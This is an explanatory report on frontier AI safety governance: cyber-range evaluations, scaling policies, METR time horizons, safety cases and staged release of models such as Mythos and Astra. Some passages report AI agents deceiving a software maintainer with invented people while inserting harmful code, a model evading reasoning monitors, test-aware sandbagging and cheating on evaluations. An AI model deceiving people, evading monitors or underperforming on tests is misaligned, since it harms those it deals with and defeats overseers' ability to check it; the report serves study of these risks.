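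A test of this kind is called a dangerous-capability evaluation. To test hacking, evaluators at first used existing "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, moved on from these puzzles because they were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely included the monitoring that a real defender would have (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). AISI now builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive tools.

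Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a well-protected company. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path that the builders had planted for models to find, but this one did not. The results, from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, were as follows:

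| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

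The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the figures do not reflect what an ordinary customer could do.

The safeguards were switched off to measure the models' full ability. Evaluators call drawing out that ability elicitation. They give the model good tools, plenty of computing power, several attempts and well-designed instructions, since a determined attacker would do the same. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy in 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously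 underestimated its models.

### Thresholds, safeguards and the decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* places a model at "Critical", its highest cyber threshold, if it has either of two abilities. The first is finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. AISI considers its results consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models. But Zero Energy is a single simulated network and the definition refers to many real systems, so the rating still requires judgement.

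A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards, usually in layers: training the model to refuse, separate classifiers that screen requests and answers, limits on access, and monitoring for abuse across many conversations. Developers also have to protect the weights, because anyone who stole them could remove all the other safeguards.

Testing the safeguards is a separate job from testing the model. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, which test whether a model can be tricked into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can close an account after the first few, which is why the other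 layers of protection matter.

Anthropic runs a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, and it set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks better than the programme's hundreds of participants. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared the system's findings with those from bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and declared in October that it had met the goal. Anthropic judged the result itself, though it had said beforehand how it would measure success.

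At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. That decision does not follow automatically from any threshold. Even a "Critical" rating does not always prevent release. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model in November, within about a week of AISI's tests.

### When tests are due

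Developers once tested models mainly before release. That is too late for some dangers, because a model can do harm as soon as staff begin to use it, and a thief can steal it before release.

Developers usually test at intervals during training. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The previous interval was three months, and the company found that it led teams to run tests often instead of improving them.

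Before internal use, the main concern is what the model might do to the company itself. Employees often give a model access to code, computers and experiments that no customer would get. Anthropic's policy describes the danger that such a system could manipulate the training of its successors, or the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, and monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning. Such precautions matter even when a company doesn't plan to release a model. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

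Anthropic's rule for internal models is looser. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. Staff may therefore use the model for weeks before the public can read the analysis.

### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research, but their policies differ a good deal on what happens when a model reaches one. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, still current in December 2026, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

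| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, AI research, with a more exploratory approach to misalignment |
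| Highest threshold for AI research | AI could replace all the company's researchers at up to five times their cost, or doubles the pace of progress | AI fully automates AI research, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI could do the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at similar cost |
| What triggers a halt | Lack of a strong safety argument while the company is clearly ahead, or safeguards weaker than those of uniformly careful rivals | A Critical capability for which the company has not yet specified adequate safeguards | No automatic trigger, but a response plan may put deployment or development on hold |
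| If rivals do less | The company does not promise to meet its own industry-wide recommendations alone | The company may lower its requirements, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival | Adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures |

Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks, the danger for which OpenAI has now given its highest rating. Anthropic does restrict its strongest hacking model, but this policy doesn't require it to.

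Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 instead has one list of what the company plans to do regardless of others and another of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It fears that if careful developers stopped while careless ones went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

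An appendix specifies when Anthropic will still delay. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation people worry about most. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in that case and would strongly consider it.

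GovAI judged it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Both can be right, because a promise that will be broken under pressure gives little protection, but the company still loses some trust by changing it, and the new version gives outsiders fewer fixed commitments to judge the company by.

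### A threshold met by expectation

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic reported in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. This resembles the test case of a company that cannot rule out that its model would greatly speed up work on a successor, except that Anthropic has now concluded that the speed-up is coming.

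To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate the company has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation is responsible for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to still greater acceleration. If developers normally use three times as much computation each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined result is a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough, because twice the work does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

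In July Anthropic made a further change, under which the threshold would not be met if AI were helping enormously but progress from other sources had slowed enough to keep the overall pace level. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The policy allows the company to "observe or expect" the doubling. The filing relies on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, had said that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Relying on expectation makes sense for a warning, because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research that caused it is over. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not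 seen, and the filing does not specify which models the company has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

Even the observed figures were close to the threshold. Anthropic's risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that the report's figures implied 1.97, according to Zinner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic had redacted most of what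 the evaluators found most informative.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to record all critical development work and have AI search the records for threats, including those from its own models. It also plans ambitious security research, deeper alignment tests and risk reports with outside review. Its promises to delay apply only once a "highly capable" model exists or is imminent, and it defines such a model as one that crosses this same threshold. Because Anthropic met the threshold through its forecast and not through any current model, it is unclear whether those promises now apply. Anthropic says in the filing that it is still evaluating the implications.

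### How long a task can a model do?

The best-known outside measure of progress towards automated research is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to models and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the chance that the model succeeds is roughly

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

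where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, and h is the time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model spends on it.

METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

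A success rate of one half is too low for most work. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. The 50% figure may matter more to a developer worried about hacking, because an attacker can fail many times and still do great damage.

METR's title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that existing tests are becoming too easy. The tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in a February progress report, so the best models soon succeeded at nearly all of them. Calibrating longer tasks takes a lot of specialists' time, since having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours. Other tests have the same problem. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on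 the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws.

Comparing models with people is also becoming less useful. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them, so human times are little help in judging which model is better. The remaining differences between models and people are in work that a computer cannot mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are directly relevant to automated research, but the results depend on who marks them.

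The time horizon trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A threshold set at a particular horizon would have the same uncertainty, though at the current pace a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

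A more serious objection is that real work is messier than any test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison tests a conversion from another capability index, not METR's own measurements, but it is a good reason not to equate 27 hours on a test with 27 hours of a researcher's job.

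### Why a passed test is not proof of safety

Tests are much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out, partly for statistical reasons. Twelve successes in twelve runs show, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would beat Zero Energy at least 78% of the time. If it had failed all twelve, its true success rate could still have been as high as 22%. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 failures in a row, and showing that it was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. At $168 each, 30,000 runs would cost roughly $5 million and cover only one network and one way of instructing the model.

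A model's results may differ from one test to another. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model solved every challenge in network attack simulation and in finding and exploiting flaws. But it had no success against fully hardened targets, and it evaded detection only 52% of the time, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The model later solved AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The two sets of targets were not equally hard, and AISI's setup error may have helped the model. Still, a developer that had treated the earlier result as proof of a limit on the model's abilities would have been overconfident.

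A model may also recognise a test and behave differently than it would in use, for example by acting more cautiously or hiding an ability. Better elicitation does not solve this problem, because the weak result comes from the model itself. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had AI review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though it found many cases of cheating. It also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of facts about the model that could have made the results misleading. These checks help only if the written reasoning accurately reflects how the model reached its answers and the developer completes the checklist accurately.

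### Safety cases and risk reports

If a test cannot prove safety, a developer needs another basis for going on, such as a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model will not make a successful attack on a power grid significantly more likely", then breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can find the weakest one.

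*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, that it would not cause the harm even if it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The inability argument is the easiest to support with tests and the first to fail as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would support an inability argument to some extent. For the Astra models, a safety case about hacking has to depend on safeguards, which are harder to test because attackers adapt to them.

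Anthropic used to prescribe lists of controls for future models, but it found them too rigid and now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" instead. At the threshold Anthropic has just met, the argument would need to show that no user, even one backed by a state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model. It would need to show the same for the company's staff, including the chief executive. It would also need to show that the models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. By then, AI may be doing much of the analysis, so reviewers would have to consider whether the models had tampered with the evidence.

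This flexibility makes compliance harder to check than it would be with a list of required controls, because people can disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty and would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are good enough.

A safety case covers one system in one use, whereas a risk report covers a company's models together. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, it must describe the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards in place and how well they work, the remaining risk, and whether the models have crossed a threshold. It must also explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk, and record where its practice has differed from the previous report's description.

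If the company admits that the risk is high across the industry but defends going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps choose its directors, must both approve the report. The company can still use this argument, but these requirements make doing so more awkward.

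### When the test does the harm

To find out what a model can do, evaluators remove its safeguards and have it attempt attacks. This went wrong at AISI in July 2026, when agents with access to the open internet acted against real targets 19 times during cyber evaluations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that 17 of these actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer noticed and refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but called it the clearest case it had seen of such behaviour in the real world without specific prompting.

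The programmer Willison considered the attacks "entirely unsurprising". AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the classifiers meant to prevent misuse. Those conditions differ from commercial use, and AISI advised caution in interpreting the incident. The conditions explain why nothing stopped the agents, but not why an agent would deceive a stranger to complete its task.

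The institute is now building real-time monitoring and finer network controls into its evaluations. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute has also scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour it had missed. Anthropic found four other incidents in evaluations built by an outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A reliably isolated network would have prevented both kinds of accident, though it would have made the institute's tests less realistic.

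## How should a powerful model be released?

A developer that has tested a model and decided to go ahead still has to choose who may use it. It can keep the model for its own staff, share it with a few vetted organisations, or sell restricted access through a programming interface, which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's servers. It can also open the model to everyone, or publish the weights. Staged release means widening access in steps as evidence about harm comes in.

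| Who has access | What the developer can observe | What it can limit | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | Everything the model does, if it keeps records | Tasks, tools and network connections | The model itself |
| A few vetted organisations | Whatever the agreement lets it record | Who uses the model, and for what | Any partner's access |
| Customers of a restricted interface | Requests and answers | Topics, volume, and how much raw output customers see | Any account |
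| The general public | Requests and answers, from far more people it knows little about | Topics and volume | Any account, or the whole service |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Nothing | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce | Nothing |

Developers lose the most control over a model at the last step of release, when they let people download it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because it had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed with the order but switched both models off for every customer the same day (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It restored general access about two weeks later (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Nobody could have carried out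 such an order if people had already downloaded the models.

A company can only respond to misuse it notices. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. OpenAI monitors the reasoning and actions of GPT-6 Astra whenever a customer's task involves tools. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

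Staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through its own servers before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023).

### GPT-2

OpenAI carried out the best-known early staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, which was impressive at the time. It published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, in February, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

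Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explained that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions of GPT-2 to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. Releasing the model in stages over nine months gave its staff time to study each version before releasing a bigger one. During that time, OpenAI worked with four universities and institutes, including Cornell University, which studied how easily machine-written disinformation fooled people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute, which studied how extremists might use the model.

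OpenAI also watched online forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding, and Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted much of their interest. This monitoring could reveal little about state-backed groups, which do not plan operations on public forums.

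A group of students at Brown University soon published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could no longer stop a determined group from building such a model, since OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released a smaller version.

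Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention and of keeping a scientific result from the people who would normally check it. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton titled a blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". The harm OpenAI feared did not materialise during the release, which partly supports the critics, though a sensible precaution can turn out to be unnecessary. A more serious problem is that OpenAI could not learn much about the most capable attackers by waiting, because it had no way to observe them.

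### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws in real software. One, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company worried most that the model could turn flaws into working attacks and link them together. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a machine.

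In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company named launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and said it had also given access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, and to attack their own systems to find weak points. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Access then widened in steps:

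| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview |
| June 9 | The general public | Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with stronger safeguards |
| August 21 | Anthropic's enterprise customers | Code scans by Mythos 5, without access to the model itself |
| October 6 | Verified security professionals, including individuals | Mythos 5.1, with fewer safeguards than usual |

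The June 2 group included operators of power, water and healthcare systems. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also reportedly received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for general access, and that the difficulty lay in making them both strong and precise. Surprisingly, the public release of Fable 5 came only a week later. Its safeguards seem to have favoured strength over precision, since they passed risky requests to a weaker model and also caught some legitimate security work. Anthropic told customers that outside testers had found no method that broadly defeated these safeguards, but that somebody probably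 would eventually.

The August step restricted access differently, by giving customers only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from letting people instruct a model directly, because an attacker can try to steer it. A customer who receives only the list can't ask for a working attack. This seems a promising way to share the benefits of a dangerous ability, at least where the useful result can be separated from the harmful one as easily as a repair can from an attack.

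### Did defenders use the time?

Withholding a model leaves the flaws in existing software in place, and other developers will build models that can find them. The head start it gives defenders helps only if they use it to fix those flaws, and it ends when attackers get a model of similar ability.

Suppose attackers get such a model six months after defenders do. If defenders can fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, only a quarter will be left by then. If fixing half of them takes two years, 84% will be left, and the delay will have achieved little.

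Some organisations fixed flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Businesses also used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, so defenders could have made some of this progress without the restricted model.

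The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software have been slower. Some asked Anthropic to send reports less quickly because they needed more time to write repairs. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 629 repairs, or about 12%. At that rate, roughly three repairs a day since April, the rest would take about four years. Users then have to install the repairs.

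The backlog may be less alarming than it looks. Anthropic sent more than half of the reports without an independent check, so some are probably false alarms. It also may not know about every repair. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings in Anthropic's public records. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, but the software's maintainers gave only 51.3% of them those ratings. Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, also found 202 repairs in one part of the records and 421 in another.

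### How soon do other models catch up?

Attackers can use an ability without anyone watching them once an open-weight model has it, if not before. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best such model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) had reported the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months.

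By Epoch AI's measure, open models have been an average of four months behind across all abilities since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have already seen, so the private tests may give the better estimate. The practical gap has also narrowed. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful.

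If the average gap of six to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it by early November 2026, though an unusually large advance may take longer to match. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, between December 2026 and June 2027. On either estimate, most of the head start is gone, and Anthropic still knows of no fix for more than 4,000 of the flaws it has reported. The delay has therefore helped Firefox users more than users of small open-source projects.

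### Checking the customer

OpenAI began by focusing more on who was using its models. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, it verifies security professionals and relaxes its filters for them, but still restricts requests that could cause real-world harm. A week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

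Checking users' identities makes sense because attackers and defenders often make the same requests. For example, a defender may need to build an exploit to learn whether a flaw matters. A filter based only on the request must either refuse both the attacker and the defender or help both. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had complained about refusals by the time OpenAI offered them the more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber in August.

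The companies' methods have since become more alike. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for defenders, and promised it to paying customers within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Other defenders were to get access later through Daybreak Blue, part of the same programme. Sam Altman apologised to frustrated users for the staggered release, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

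Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now has three levels. The lowest covers work such as analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply for it with a government identity document and should get a decision in two days. The second is open only to organisations and allows them to develop attacks for authorised tests. The third is for people who test systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users per organisation, and the US government helps review applications. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse.

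Such checks establish who a user is, but not what they will do or who else might gain access to their account. There were reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview soon after its launch. SingerLewak's *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026) noted at the end of April that an outside supplier was reportedly involved and that Anthropic had not explained how the access happened.

Companies can also lift safeguards only in the fields where they trust a user. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it planned to give some biomedical researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards still in place, according to the technology site VKTR.

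### Who chooses the trusted few?

Vetted access gives AI companies a lot of power over the security industry. For two months, organisations lobbied Anthropic to let them use Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that the companies were deciding which defenders got the best tools while finding a way to make money from models they considered dangerous.

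Anthropic can reply that it chose organisations whose software many people depend on. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners added in June could affect more than 100 million people, and a repair to a browser protects even users who have never heard of the programme. This is a good reason to favour the Linux Foundation, but a weaker one to favour one security company over a rival that sells a similar product. Small firms may also find the entry requirements harder to meet. A testing firm without recognised credentials that wants to develop attacks needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work for a client.

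*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, decide who gets early access. Outside auditors would then have less reason to fear that the developer would shut them out for publishing unflattering results. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over projects like Glasswing, but by October the company was still choosing participants itself, with the government involved only at the highest level.

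Researchers without early access also find it hard to check a company's claims. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. His main objection was that Anthropic would not release the details. Epoch AI distinguished finding a flaw from building an attack that uses it, and concluded from about fifteen benchmarks that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building attacks. Anthropic restricted the model mainly because of that ability, so the restriction could be justified even if Schneier is right about finding flaws.

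A company can benefit from calling its product dangerous even when it is telling the truth. But the programmer Willison, who had nothing to gain from the announcement, accepted the reasoning for the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The evidence of danger is also much better than it was for GPT-2. OpenAI warned in 2019 of misuse that nobody had yet seen, whereas Mozilla has repaired the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Still, companies could answer the charge that they are seeking publicity more convincingly if they let independent researchers compare restricted models with public ones on the same code.

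### Should developers publish the weights?

Once a model's weights are published, no one controls who can use it. People can adapt the model to their own needs, run it without sending private data to an AI company, and study its inner workings. Speakers of languages with few written texts may benefit in particular, because they can adapt a model that has already learned from other languages. No company or government can switch the model off. Fable 5's customers lost access to it in a single evening in June, which would worry a hospital or foreign government that relied on it.

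The same independence makes open weights dangerous when a model has a harmful ability. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do afterwards. If somebody finds a new way to misuse a model on Anthropic's servers, the company can add a filter the same day. Once people have copies of the weights, the developer can publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one.

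Because publishing a model's weights can't be undone, hosted access has the advantage of leaving the company free to publish them later. The company also learns more by waiting than in many other cases, since it can watch how customers try to misuse the model.

Supporters of open weights reply that a release should be judged by the harm it adds. If people can already download a model that is just as good at hacking, publishing another adds little risk, and withholding it denies everyone the benefits. This argument is convincing for most models, because they are behind the open frontier. It does not apply to the first open model with a new dangerous ability, because releasing it ends every defender's head start at once. A developer also cannot assume that a rival will soon publish an equivalent model, because if every developer reasoned that way, their own releases would make the prediction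 true.

How long developers hold back a model's weights should depend on how long defenders need to prepare. Mozilla could repair hundreds of flaws between two versions of a browser, so a few months' delay was useful. If a model could help people design a new pathogen, defenders might need to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade billions of people to take it. A delay of four to seven months would be far too short for that, and developers would need a much stronger reason to publish the weights at all.

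## How can development be slowed without being stopped?

Holding back a finished model gives defenders time, but its developer can still use it to build a better one. Pacing would limit how fast developers build better models. Between July and November 2026, the idea of pacing went from a staff petition to an outline for federal law. Its value depends largely on how much safer developers can make AI in the extra time, which nobody has measured.

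### From a petition to an outline for a law

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28 were concerned that AI capabilities might advance faster than anyone could understand or control once AI research is automated, which their companies believe could be close. In the text reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz, they wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that they did not want a pause.

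In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted an estimate that this was about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was notably absent. Willison (2026) reported a later count of 1,324, which included Ilya Sutskever. The signatories are too small a share of the workforce to show what the companies as a whole believe, but some of them run research there.

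The day after the petition appeared, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reported. On September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety urged the companies to pace development together. In their letter, they said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

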